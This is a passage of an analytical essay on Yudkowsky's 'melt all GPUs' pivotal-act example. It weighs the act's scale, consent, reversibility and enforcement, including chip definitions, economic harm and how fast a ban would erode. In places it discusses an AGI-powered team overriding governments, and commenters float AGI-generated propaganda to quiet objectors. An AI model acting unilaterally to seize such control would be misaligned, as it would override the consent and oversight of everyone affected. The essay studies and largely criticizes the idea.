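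Alexander gives a Soviet example of planners who couldn't foresee the exceptions. The state told funeral directors how many coffins to make, based on a forecast of deaths. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, the funeral directors made the other 200 anyway. Someone on the spot could see that the extra coffins were unnecessary, but nobody at the centre could have listed in advance every case where people should depart from the plan. An AI ordered to melt every GPU would need such a list, unless the operators trusted it to judge for itself what mattered to people. Relying on its judgment would remove much of the simplicity that made the task attractive.

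Operators also need less knowledge to carry out a prohibition than to judge whether it is a good idea. They could recognize a GPU without knowing what its owner uses it for or how much harm its loss would do. If Hayek was right that no central authority can collect this kind of information, they would have to accept the harm without being able to measure it. They might reasonably do so to prevent the death of everyone, but would have much less excuse if the risk were moderate.

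Once the chips were gone, anyone who could make new ones would also learn from prices that buyers would pay a fortune for them, which the operators would not want known. The price changes that help people cope with a prohibition also encourage some of them to get around it, so Hayek's argument supports a single act of destruction more clearly than a ban that has to last.

### Scott's four conditions

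In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott tried to explain why so many schemes to improve human life ended in disaster. His examples include the collectivization of Soviet farms, the Great Leap Forward in China, and the forced movement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, J. Bradford DeLong (1999) expected every economist to read the book as the last stage of the Austrian school's long struggle against central planning, in which Hayek was a leading figure. Scott, however, writes that his case is not an argument for the unfettered markets Hayek wanted, and that large-scale capitalism can erase local differences as thoroughly as a state can.

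Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning require four things together:

1. Officials simplify society and nature so that they can record and control them from the centre.
2. The planners hold what he calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical confidence that experts can design a rational social order.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use its full power to carry out the design.
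4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

The GPU example meets the first condition in a limited way. Scott illustrates simplification with the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials who cared about revenue saw a forest as a quantity of saleable timber. They left out the leaves peasants fed to cattle, the bark used in medicines, and nearly everything else people did in the woods. Someone who sees the world's GPUs only as possible parts of a dangerous AI simplifies in a similar way by ignoring everything else the chips do. But the operators would simplify only one class of objects, while Scott's officials mapped whole populations and their land. Scott also regards such simplifications as unremarkable tools of modern government, which can be used to provide welfare as well as to oppress people.

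The second condition is mostly absent. High modernists wanted to remake people's work habits, living patterns and moral conduct, whereas the operators would have no design for any of these. Yudkowsky doesn't share the high modernists' optimism either, since he expects attempts to align a powerful AI to fail on the present course. The operators would still need great confidence in their own engineering, since everyone's life would depend on it. This resembles the high modernists' faith in technical experts, but it concerns a machine rather than how people should live.

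The third condition is much harder for a defender of the act to deal with. Whoever controlled the AI might be a company rather than a state, but would have more power to coerce than any state has had, and would be using it. Scott observes that wars, revolutions and depressions encourage people to seize emergency powers. A team that believed the world might end within months would have an even stronger argument for seizing them.

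The fourth condition also holds in practice, though for a different reason. In Scott's cases, a war, a revolution or an economic collapse had usually weakened civil society beforehand. In the example, newspapers, courts and parliaments could be working normally and still be unable to stop the machines. But they would survive the act and could then protest, pass laws or try to hold the operators responsible, whereas Scott's peasants often had no such institutions. Whether the surviving institutions had any real influence would depend on what the operators did with their AI afterwards.

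Scott says that all four conditions are necessary for a "full-fledged disaster", so by his account melting all GPUs would not be one, because it involves no design for a new social order. The act might still do a great deal of damage by succeeding. Scott argues that planned farms and cities failed because every formal plan depends on informal habits and local skills, which the planners had overlooked. Workers can bring a factory almost to a halt just by following the rules exactly. Operators who only destroy things need no cooperation from the people on the spot, so the act could succeed completely where a collective farm would have failed.

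The example comes close to meeting two of Scott's conditions, that the planners are powerful and that everyone else is helpless to resist them. Scott gives particular weight to this combination. He writes that high-modernist ideas were not dangerous in themselves and could even encourage useful reforms in parliamentary countries where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. The operators in the example wouldn't have to negotiate with anyone.

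### Why a speed limit is different

A defender of pivotal acts can answer that the charge is too broad. Every law is written to change what people do, and the police enforce it even against those who opposed it. If melting GPUs is social engineering for these reasons, then so are speed limits and compulsory schooling, and the label doesn't help us judge whether the act is wrong.

Popper, Hayek and Scott would all accept part of this answer, and neither they nor Alexander objects to deliberate change in general. Popper recommended piecemeal social engineering. Hayek wrote that the dispute about planning is over who should plan, not whether people should plan at all. Scott says he is not making an anarchist case against the state and that, short of the authoritarian extreme, people have to weigh each intervention's benefits against its drawbacks. Alexander points out that every society carries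 out projects that inconvenience some people and benefit others.

But the answer works only against someone who treats social engineering as all or nothing. Melting all GPUs differs from lowering a speed limit mostly in degree, and people can estimate how much. Together, the three older writers and the online critics suggest looking at scale, consent, reversibility, and the control that has to continue afterwards.

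| Criterion | What to estimate | A town's speed limit | Melting all GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How many people and institutions have to change what they do | Drivers in one town | Everyone who relies on the chips, in every country |
| Consent | What share of them agreed beforehand, directly or through a government they can remove | Residents, through an elected council | Nobody outside the group that acts, in the usual version |
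| Reversibility | How much time and money people would need to restore the earlier state | A vote and some new signs | Enough to manufacture the chips again |
| Continuing control | How many people must monitor and enforce the change, with what powers, and for how long | Traffic police, while the limit lasts | None for the melting itself, but perhaps a great deal to keep the chips from returning |

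An act that scores badly on all four criteria is social engineering in the sense that worried Popper and Scott, whatever its purpose. It could still be justified. Someone certain that everyone would otherwise die might accept the act however badly it scored, and critics would then have to dispute the forecast or offer a better alternative. The criteria show only that an act meant to prevent one thing does not necessarily leave society alone.

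For the same reason, the criteria do not include an act's purpose. The advocates and the critics mostly agree that the operators would be trying to prevent a catastrophe. They disagree about how much we can conclude from this, so a criterion that counted a preventive purpose in an act's favour would assume that the advocates are right.

The scores can also vary independently. If every parliament in the world voted to abolish the leap year, the change would be enormous in scale, but it would have broad consent, be easy to reverse and need hardly any policing. A landlord who secretly watches one tenant affects very few people but still does something seriously wrong. The critic who complained about turning politics into technology was mainly concerned with consent, and Andrew Critch has made a related case for reaching safety through a process that many institutions share. Popper's emphasis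 on correcting mistakes is an argument for reversibility. Even a reversible act may cause permanent losses, though, since a firm that goes bankrupt while the chips are gone may not reopen when they return.

Continuing control is easy to overlook because an act can be very brief while the arrangements that preserve its effect last for decades. Governments that have banned dangerous technologies have needed such arrangements, and the operators would too if they wanted to end the acute risk period for good. A more reversible act would also need more control, because the more easily people could rebuild the chips, the more policing the operators would need to make the act last. If people could never rebuild them, the operators would need no police, but nobody could undo a mistake. An advocate therefore can't claim that the act would be easy to reverse and would also need little continuing control,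 unless the danger goes away in the meantime, for instance because researchers have learned to align AGI.

Scale may be the hardest of the four to estimate in this case. It depends on which chips count as GPUs and on how many people rely on them, often without knowing it.

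## What "all GPUs" covers and who depends on it

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Ngo soon asked what exactly the nanobots would melt. One asked how they could recognize a computer, and what would happen to computing spread over many small machines. Another pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of a GPU's work. Yudkowsky could leave these questions open because he does not advocate the act and uses it mainly to indicate a level of power. But people who call the act narrow need to answer them, because they assume that the operators can identify the target without a view of how society should work, and that destroying it would have only small effects on everything else.

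### Telling a GPU from other chips

Nearly every computer has a CPU, or central processing unit, which runs its programs and does a few things at a time very quickly. A CPU can also train a neural network, though much more slowly than a GPU. Peddie (2026), in *There are 11 types of AI processors*, writes that an ordinary processor can do the necessary mathematics "if you aren't in a hurry".

One participant in an online discussion put the advantage of GPUs over CPUs at about 20 to 1. At that ratio, a job that takes three months on GPUs would take five years on the same number of CPUs, although someone with enough money could buy more CPUs. A rule that exempted CPUs would leave open a slow and expensive way of building AI, and the operators would have to tighten the rule as CPUs improved.

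Some companies also design chips purely for AI that are not GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake in *AI Chip Architectures*. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures such chips against the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's TPUs at the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s. If the operators took "GPU" literally, they would destroy the graphics chip in every phone but leave these AI chips running.

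This is why "GPU" in the example has to mean any AI chip, but the industry has no sharp definition of "AI chip" either. Peddie's market research firm counts 399 AI processors from 162 companies. It first listed only two kinds of chip, then added others after their makers objected. It now includes some ordinary processors because their manufacturers present them as AI processors.

One participant suggested that chip designers would respond to the rule by working out which features the machines looked for and building an AI chip without them, so a rule that prevented this might have to cover many more of today's chips. US export controls have already had this problem. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which exchanged data at 400.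 A year later the government dropped the data-rate test and set a limit on computing power that also covered the RTX 4090, a video game card. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. The 2023 rule also treated some less powerful chips more leniently if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres.

Computing power spread across many homes is also hard to cover with a rule. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life, and Folding@home uses them to simulate proteins for medical research. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Folding@home's network passed 10¹⁸ operations a second, although most of its machines were ordinary home computers. A rule that assessed each machine separately would miss such a network, so covering it would mean treating hundreds of thousands of homes as one computer. Training a large AI model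 this way is much harder than simulating proteins, because the machines have to exchange data constantly and home internet connections are slow. The operators might decide to ignore home computers for that reason, but this would be safe only if nobody found a better method.

### Three rules and five machines

Suppose the operators had to choose one of three rules:

1. Destroy every GPU.
2. Destroy any system with more than one networked GPU.
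3. Destroy any computer that can do more than 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The second rule follows Yudkowsky's remark, in the discussion below the conversation, that an act would count as pivotal if it melted all the GPU farms and prevented anyone from building new systems above that size. Networking matters because, as Bensinger and colleagues note, giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of "connecting ten times as many GPUs". The third rule comes from a reader who asked whether that was the plan and proposed an exception for humans, presumably because 10¹⁵ is also a common rough estimate for the human brain.

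The third rule is incomplete unless it specifies which operations count. Computers store each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and calculations with more bits are more precise but slower. Weather and physics simulations often use 64 bits, while AI works well with far fewer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, 8-bit numbers are now common for both training and running AI models, and a chip's top speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

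The limit of 10¹⁵ is 1,000 trillion. Nvidia's specifications list the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, nearly twice the limit, but 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, just below it. AIMultiple's *AI chip makers* lists AMD's MI430X, a newer chip for both science and AI, at 288 trillion with 64-bit numbers. So a rule that counted 64-bit operations would not cover a single chip of either kind.

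Five machines show how differently the three rules work:

- **A games console.** Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro has one GPU, built into its main chip, which does about 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second.
- **A gaming card.** Nvidia's RTX 5090 does about 838 trillion 8-bit operations, and twice as many with 4-bit numbers.
- **A hospital scanner's workstation.** Manufacturers use many different cards to process the images. This example assumes two Nvidia RTX A4000s, which do about 150 trillion 8-bit operations each.
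- **A weather-forecasting machine.** The US government forecasts the weather on twin supercomputers called Dogwood and Cactus. They do their calculations on CPUs, and each reaches about 14,500 trillion 64-bit operations.
- **An AI data centre.** Amazon built one for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and filled it with Trainium chips. Epoch AI put its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100s and its cost at $35 billion. It was then the largest known AI data centre, though SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

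The table shows which machines each rule would cover if the operators read "GPU" literally and counted a GPU as networked only when it shares work with another GPU.

| Machine | Every GPU | More than one networked GPU | Over 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games console | Yes | No | No |
| Gaming card | Yes | No | No at 8 bits, yes at 4 bits |
| Scanner workstation | Yes | Yes | No |
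| Weather supercomputer | No | No | Yes |
| AI data centre | No | No | Yes |

Under the first two rules, the hospital loses its workstation, while what was recently the world's largest AI data centre survives. If "GPU" means any AI chip, all three rules cover the data centre, but the other rows stay the same. Under the second rule, the hospital still loses its two modest cards, while a gamer keeps one that is more than twice as fast as both combined.

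The scope of the second rule also depends on what "networked" means. If an internet connection is enough, the rule covers nearly every console and hardly differs from the first. If the rule covers only GPUs that share a task, someone has to find out what the GPUs are running.

The third rule matches the danger more closely because it is based on what a computer can do. It spares the console and the hospital's machines but destroys a computer that forecasts storms. It also works poorly for groups of small machines, since four PlayStation 5 Pros working together would exceed the limit.

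Each rule is thus a choice about whose use of computers matters. Under the first, no use of a GPU counts. The second favours individuals with one card over institutions with several, and the third favours small users over scientists who need large machines. The operators could exempt hospitals and weather services by name, but they would then have to decide about universities, banks and armies too.

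A defender can answer, drawing on Hayek's argument, that the operators could apply the third rule without knowing what a weather forecast is, but they would still be deciding that losing the forecasts was acceptable.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The estimate covers only chips made specially for AI, so it leaves out consoles and phones. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would be about 50 million by the end of 2026.

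The New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. At that price, the 20 million H100 equivalents would have cost $1 trillion. This figure is only a rough guide to what the owners would lose, because it includes buildings and power equipment that would survive, and because prices differ between chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest likely went to smaller developers, to fields such as biology and robotics, and to the programs that choose what people see on sites like Instagram. Melting every AI chip to stop a handful of leading companies would therefore probably destroy more computing power used by others than by those companies.

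Many of the leading companies' chips also serve the public. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to run its products, which now have around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

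The owners and users of GPUs are often in different places. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most of the direct property loss would therefore be American, but people in every country would lose services they reach over the internet.

Many of these people use AI without depending on it. Three quarters of American businesses still don't use it, and many of the others could go back to how they worked a few years ago. Yudkowsky wrote "melt all GPUs" in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 alone, so most of what the operators would destroy is very new. A defender of the act can point out that people managed without this hardware until recently. But the same growth means that the act would do more damage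 each year.

Losing AI weather forecasts could lead to deaths. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, which can give people an extra day to prepare. If the operators destroyed every AI chip but left the CPUs, forecasters would lose that model and return to their older methods. If they applied the third rule instead, the model might survive on a few small chips. But AI weather models start from a description of the current atmosphere, which weather centres produce on supercomputers like Dogwood. Without those supercomputers, forecasters would have no good data to put into the model.

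The economy depends on building data centres as well as on using them. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Nvidia alone may sell as much as $428 billion of products this year, mostly for data centres (Martin, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or almost 40% of the total. The net contribution was smaller, because much of the equipment was imported and economists subtract imports when calculating output.

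Rebuilding after an ordinary disaster creates work, but here the aim would be that nobody replaces the chips, so most of this spending would stop. Lenders would hold loans secured on data centres that could no longer earn anything, and many people's pensions would shrink because pension funds own shares in the companies.

### A much smaller outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Health care companies lost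 the most, about $1.9 billion.

Melting GPUs would be harder to recover from than the CrowdStrike update, which didn't damage any hardware. Technicians could restart the affected computers, though often only by going to each one in person, and CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows software was running again within a week. The owners of melted chips would need new ones, which the operators would not want them to have.

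In another respect, the comparison overstates the harm. The outage struck computers at check-in desks and on hospital wards, where work stops when screens go blank. Most AI chips are in data centres, and people can do without many of the services they provide for a while. Parametrix also modelled only large American companies, so its figure is not a global total, and it cannot sensibly be scaled up to 20 million chips.

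The outage is better evidence about hidden dependence. Probably few of Delta's passengers knew that their flight relied on CrowdStrike. A company may know just as little about which of its suppliers rely on AI chips, and the operators would know even less.

### Destroying more computers or fewer

A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's example described the choice of target as a curve. The more computers the operators destroyed, the longer they would delay AGI, and destroying every computer would suspend its development indefinitely. But destroying more computers would also disrupt the economy more, because people use them to run supply chains and do other useful work.

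Suppose a rule covers every computer at or above a certain power. Lowering that threshold leaves less computing power for building AGI but does more harm to everybody else. The act can be both sufficient and narrow in effect only if some threshold leaves too little computing power for a dangerous AGI while still doing little harm.

The largest data centres are the most promising narrower target, because companies have concentrated so much computing power there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A rule limited to sites like these would exempt game consoles, gaming cards and hospital workstations, and the people setting it could easily make the size threshold high enough to exempt weather supercomputers too.

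But R(x) would still be large. The other 56% of the stock at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to about 11 million H100s, more than six times what OpenAI was then using for all its research and products. It would be harder to use for a single training run because it is spread over many places, though some sites that Epoch AI does not cover may also be large. H(x) would not be small either, since companies use big data centres to run services for hundreds of millions of people.

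To reduce R(x) further, the operators would have to target smaller computers, which would do more harm. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AGI needs, or therefore where the operators could stop. If it needs an enormous amount, they could leave most people's computers alone. Yudkowsky expects the requirement to fall as algorithms improve, which would push the operators to target smaller computers and do more harm.

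### Small compared with extinction

Defenders of large pivotal acts can reply that all these losses are tiny compared with the death of everyone. Yudkowsky sets an extreme standard in *AGI Ruin*, where he accepts nearly even odds of killing more than a billion people and calls smaller chances of fewer deaths "a nice luxury". He was explaining how little he asks of alignment, not recommending that anyone melt the chips, but by that standard a world without AI chips would be a very good result.

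The arithmetic supports this reply if the danger is large. About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. The loss of AI chips seems unlikely to kill that many. If the act reduced the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and failures in hospitals and storm warnings might kill more people than that. The reply therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the act would prevent it.

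Even if the forecast is right, it justifies the harm without reducing it. During the Mississippi flood of April 1927, the Louisiana authorities dynamited a levee at Caernarvon to protect New Orleans. They wanted only to lower the river, but the water flooded much of two neighbouring parishes and drove about 10,000 people from their homes. The danger to the city was a serious reason to do it, but it did not lessen the damage to the parishes. Levees further upstream soon broke too, and New Orleans would probably have escaped anyway.

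A defender of melting GPUs could concede that the act would have large side effects and argue that people should accept them to avoid extinction. The defender would then be asking everyone who relies on the chips to bear a heavy loss because of a forecast, as the people of the two parishes did.

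## Keeping the chips from being rebuilt

Melting every GPU in the world would leave the chip factories standing, along with the engineers who run them and the companies that want their products. Premise 4 of the argument for pure prevention is that the act is over once the operators carry it out. This is true of the melting itself, but the acute risk period would start again once people replaced the chips, so a defender of the premise has to explain why people wouldn't replace them.

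### How fast the chips could return

If the world's AI computing capacity grew to 2.6 times its size in a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, then (2.6 − 1) ÷ 2.6 of it, or about 60%, came from chips less than a year old. Factories working at the same rate could replace the whole stock in roughly 20 months. Destroying the factories too would cause a longer delay, since companies need several years to build and equip a leading chip factory. It would also do much more harm, because some of the same factories make the processors for phones and ordinary computers.

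Readers raised the problem of rebuilding in the comments on *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch's criticism of people who plan such acts. One wrote that they had never understood what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. They expected every government to treat the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself, they argued, countries would "simply rebuild the GPU factories" and go on as before, but more hostile and more inclined to race. Another agreed that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act on its own, because something would also have to stop people from building new ones.

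The first commenter replied that any act that counted as pivotal would then require the team to become "an AGI-powered world government". The team's AI would need to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing afterwards, the team would have to govern, or take control of existing governments or win their support. Building an AI that could do all this safely seemed to the commenter not much easier than building one that fully shared human values, which the limited task was meant to avoid.

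The second commenter suggested two ways around this, though not as realistic proposals. An AGI might produce propaganda that kept governments from objecting, or it might make nanomachines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to get rid of, and do little else. The first commenter thought propaganda was just another way of running the world, and expected people to find chips that fell outside the nanomachines' definition of a GPU.

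### "Pending an unlock"

Yudkowsky had already allowed for rebuilding when he expanded on the example in 2021. In his fuller version, which he does not advocate either, the machines melt the GPU farms and also prevent "any new systems with more than 1 networked GPU". He said this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", while destroying the GPUs once would cause only a short and expensive delay. An unlock would be a decision to lift the ban, presumably once people knew how to build an aligned AGI, and much would depend on who had the power to make that decision.

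When he described the variant with a four-GPU limit, he also said the ban would have to survive government responses, interest groups' efforts to shut the team down, and attempts to build factories or clusters where the machines could not find them. He has also said that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the team must do to "prevent things from falling over immediately afterwards".

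One participant in a later discussion imagined that Iceland had carried out the act. To succeed, Iceland would have to prevent other countries from bombing the AGI's servers or arresting its researchers, and remain able to destroy new GPUs until humanity had worked out what it wanted to do next. The participant considered this much harder than disabling every GPU for a year, but suggested that a team might even move to a Moon base with ten years of supplies. The participant also thought it plausible that the whole world would give in for a decade or so after such a display of force, but considered a plan that did not depend on this better.

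The other person in the discussion had taken "melt the GPUs" to mean a single event, and concluded that the phrase described Yudkowsky's idea very badly. They wondered whether a team capable of the fuller version could go straight to building a permanent "AI security service" that would guard against dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. They also reminded readers that neither Yudkowsky nor anyone in the discussion was proposing the act.

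### Stopping or staying

Once an AI has melted the chips, it can either shut down or keep working. If it shuts down, it can't correct later problems, so its designers need extraordinary foresight. If it keeps working to oversee the ban, it does much more than a single act.

Suppose the operators choose to switch off their AI and leave behind machines that follow a fixed rule nobody can change. That rule has to cover every kind of chip anyone might invent and every way of disguising one, and include every exception people will ever need. If researchers built a large computer thirty years later to design a vaccine for a new disease, the machines would melt it.

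If the operators stay, they can make an exception for the vaccine and respond when somebody finds a loophole. But they would then be deciding, year after year, which computers everyone else may own. They would have to find out what people were building, stop those who broke the rule and settle arguments about what the rule meant, which is much of what a government does.

Operators who stayed would also need computers for their own AI. In an exchange with the writer Gwern, collected in *All of snimu's Comments + Replies*, the online commenter snimu argued that an AI enforcing a ban on GPUs must either run without them, in which case GPUs don't matter for AGI, or run on GPUs that the ban was supposed to have eliminated. The operators could avoid this problem by exempting their own chips, but they would then have the only advanced AI in the world.

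Gwern had always understood the example as a lasting ban, and thought it would be quite pivotal. Somebody might eventually collect enough CPUs to build an AGI without breaking the ban, but that would take a long time. Gwern also thought it unreasonable to demand that an act guarantee safety until the Sun becomes a red giant, since nobody demands this of any other solution. This is a fair answer to the claim that a ban is worthless unless it is perfect. How long an imperfect ban would last depends mostly on software.

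### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable AI with less computing power. A limit on hardware therefore allows increasingly capable systems, even if everyone obeys it.

Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes N chips today, and that better software halves this number every d months. After t months it takes

N × 2^(−t/d)

chips. With N = 1,000 and d = 8, ten halvings reduce the number to just under one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. One chip therefore suffices after about 80 months, or less than seven years. From then on, someone could build a dangerous AI without breaking a rule against networking two chips.

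If the AI requires a million chips today, the limit lasts about 160 months, because multiplying N by a thousand adds only another ten halvings. Raising the limit from one chip to four shortens this by two halvings, or 16 months.

The value of d is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. An older OpenAI study of image recognition, which Ngo cited to Yudkowsky in a follow-up to their first conversation, estimated a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or a halving about every 15 months.

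| Estimate of d | Time until one chip does the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 5 months (low end for language models) | 50 months |
| 8 months (central estimate for language models) | 80 months |
| 14 months (high end for language models) | 140 months |
| 15.4 months (image recognition) | 153 months |

All these estimates come from before AI systems did much AI research. If AI help has since reduced d to four months, the limit would last only 40 months at today's pace. But the act would take away the researchers' AI systems along with their chips, so today's pace probably wouldn't continue.

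Gwern gave further reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. Researchers make progress by training many networks and learning from the results, so if they can use only much slower processors, they need far longer to gain the same experience. Each generation of chip factories also costs about twice as much as the last, and investors may not pay for another one if nobody can sell large AI systems. Skills could disappear as the people who had them retired. A task also presumably requires some minimum amount of computing, just as Ford could never make enough trucks to bring the price of one down to a dollar.

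snimu thought the difference between GPUs and CPUs would matter only in the short term, because both CPUs and algorithms keep improving, and people can now run AI models from less than ten years ago on CPUs with little loss of accuracy. Gwern's answer was that running a model is much easier than training one, and that CPUs remain badly suited to training. On the narrow subject of CPUs Gwern has the better of the argument. But Yudkowsky's fuller version permits single GPUs, so researchers could go on testing ideas on a small scale, and they would still have everything that they and others had already published.

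With N = 1,000, the formula gives a limit that lasts 20 years if d is 24 months. The ban would then have to slow software progress to a third of the rate that Epoch AI's researchers estimated, which seems possible in a world without AI data centres. For the limit to last a century, d would have to be about ten years, which would mean that research had almost stopped.

Two other things could make the limit fail sooner. The formula covers training, but running a trained AI usually takes far fewer chips, so a surviving copy of a dangerous AI might need little hardware. The rule also limits the number of chips but not their power. The American company Cerebras already sells an AI processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer, from which a manufacturer would normally cut dozens of chips. If customers could use only one chip at a time, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to make it as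 large as possible.

### Down to the single chip

In their follow-up conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether governments could control AGI as they have controlled nuclear weapons. Ngo noted that someone in the 1930s might have predicted that people would be able to build atomic bombs in their back yards within a few decades, and that he would have had no good reply at the time. Yudkowsky answered that it helped a lot that not every country can mine uranium and that enrichment centrifuges stayed difficult to build. He would have been more cheerful about AGI if it too were made entirely of hardware, with no software for people to keep improving.

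He did accept that banning public GPU farms and putting all the chips used to train neural networks under government control might work for a while. If AGI were otherwise as easy to manage as nuclear weapons, he thought the great powers could keep it locked up for seven years, even as software reduced the hardware requirement 44-fold. But he thinks AGI is different because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it would produce more and more wealth as its owner turned up the power, until at some unknown point it destroyed the world.

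Yudkowsky worried more about a sudden change of method, like the one that started modern deep learning around 2006. After another such change, he said, the great powers would "need to lock down on individual GPUs". He would not be surprised if human researchers could eventually run an AGI on a 1995 home computer, although they might need a hundred or a thousand years to come close. Ngo doubted that another sudden change was coming, because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over several decades.

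They disagreed about how suddenly the requirement would fall, but even a smooth fall makes the ban harder to enforce. A thousand networked chips need a building with a large power supply, which inspectors can find, but a single chip fits in a games console, and people own hundreds of millions of those. One reader of the conversation noted that officials could start by controlling chip factories and their suppliers but might eventually have to control every GPU. The reader compared the result to a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which anybody can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials.

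To enforce the original limit, the operators would therefore have to intrude further into ordinary life just to keep the danger from growing. This is a serious problem for premise 4. They might intend to ban only data centres, and find ten years later that they had to search people's homes or let the ban fail.

### What happened to American chip controls

The US government has been trying to limit China's access to AI chips since October 2022. Its rules are much milder than melting all GPUs, since they restrict sales without destroying any chips and leave most of the world free to buy. They still show how people respond to a limit on hardware.

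Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the first two versions of the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had adapted for China by slowing the exchange of data between them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that made up for much of the lost speed. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, but allowed them again after a few months.

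Chinese companies also rented chips they could not import. Data centres in other countries bought Nvidia chips legally, and Chinese laboratories used them over the internet. Preventing this requires regulating who uses the chips as well as where they go, so officials would need to know much more about data centres' customers.

The effect of the US controls on Chinese laboratories is hard to measure, because these laboratories have also trained their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. US officials think distillation has done a lot to narrow the gap between the two countries' models. Under a worldwide ban, nobody could copy from a stronger foreign model or rent chips in a country that the rules did not cover. So people would probably get around such a ban more slowly than they have got around the US controls.

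A restriction on chips can need repeated revision. In four years the US government has repeatedly had to rewrite a rule about one class of chips, because companies found lawful ways around each version or because officials changed their minds. The operators in the GPU example would have more power than the US Commerce Department, but every company and government that wanted the chips back would be just as ingenious in trying to get around them.

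### A device with one rule

A defender of the act can reply that a permanent device with one fixed rule is not a government. It would collect no taxes and have no policy on schools or religion. Nobody could bribe it, and it could not use what it found in people's homes to blackmail them. People might come to think of it as a fact of nature, like the scarcity of uranium, which keeps people from building bombs but which nobody considers a government.

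This reply has some force. If the device did nothing else, people could choose their own laws, economies and ways of life, as long as these did not require more than one networked GPU. Someone who feared an all-powerful police force might reasonably prefer a device that could never be used for anything else. The operators would have to prevent other uses, though, since the device could probably melt other things too.

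But people would have put the device there, and everyone else would have to live under their rule without being able to repeal it. Germany's constitution has a clause of this kind, which forbids amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, such as the protection of human dignity. Its drafters are long dead and govern nobody, but judges still have to decide what the clause means in cases the drafters did not foresee, and Germans can argue with the judges. In the GPU example, the device would have to decide whether two chips in a hospital count as networked, and the hospital could not appeal.

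The rule would also have to stay adequate without anybody revising it. The operators could try to allow for better software by setting a much stricter limit than they need at first. Suppose better software halves the computing power needed for the same result every eight months. A limit meant to hold for an extra 20 years would then have to be 2³⁰ times lower, or about a billionth of what would be safe today. If the starting point were a single modern gaming card, that would be roughly the speed of a home computer from the 1980s. Even if the ban slowed progress to one halving every two years, the limit would have to be about a thousandth of the card's speed, which would still rule out most modern computers.

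So a device with a fixed rule can avoid being a government if the ban is short or research slows a lot. A longer ban needs either a rule so strict that it changes how everybody lives from the first day, or somebody with the authority to tighten the rule later. Yudkowsky's "unlock" also requires somebody with the authority to switch the device off.

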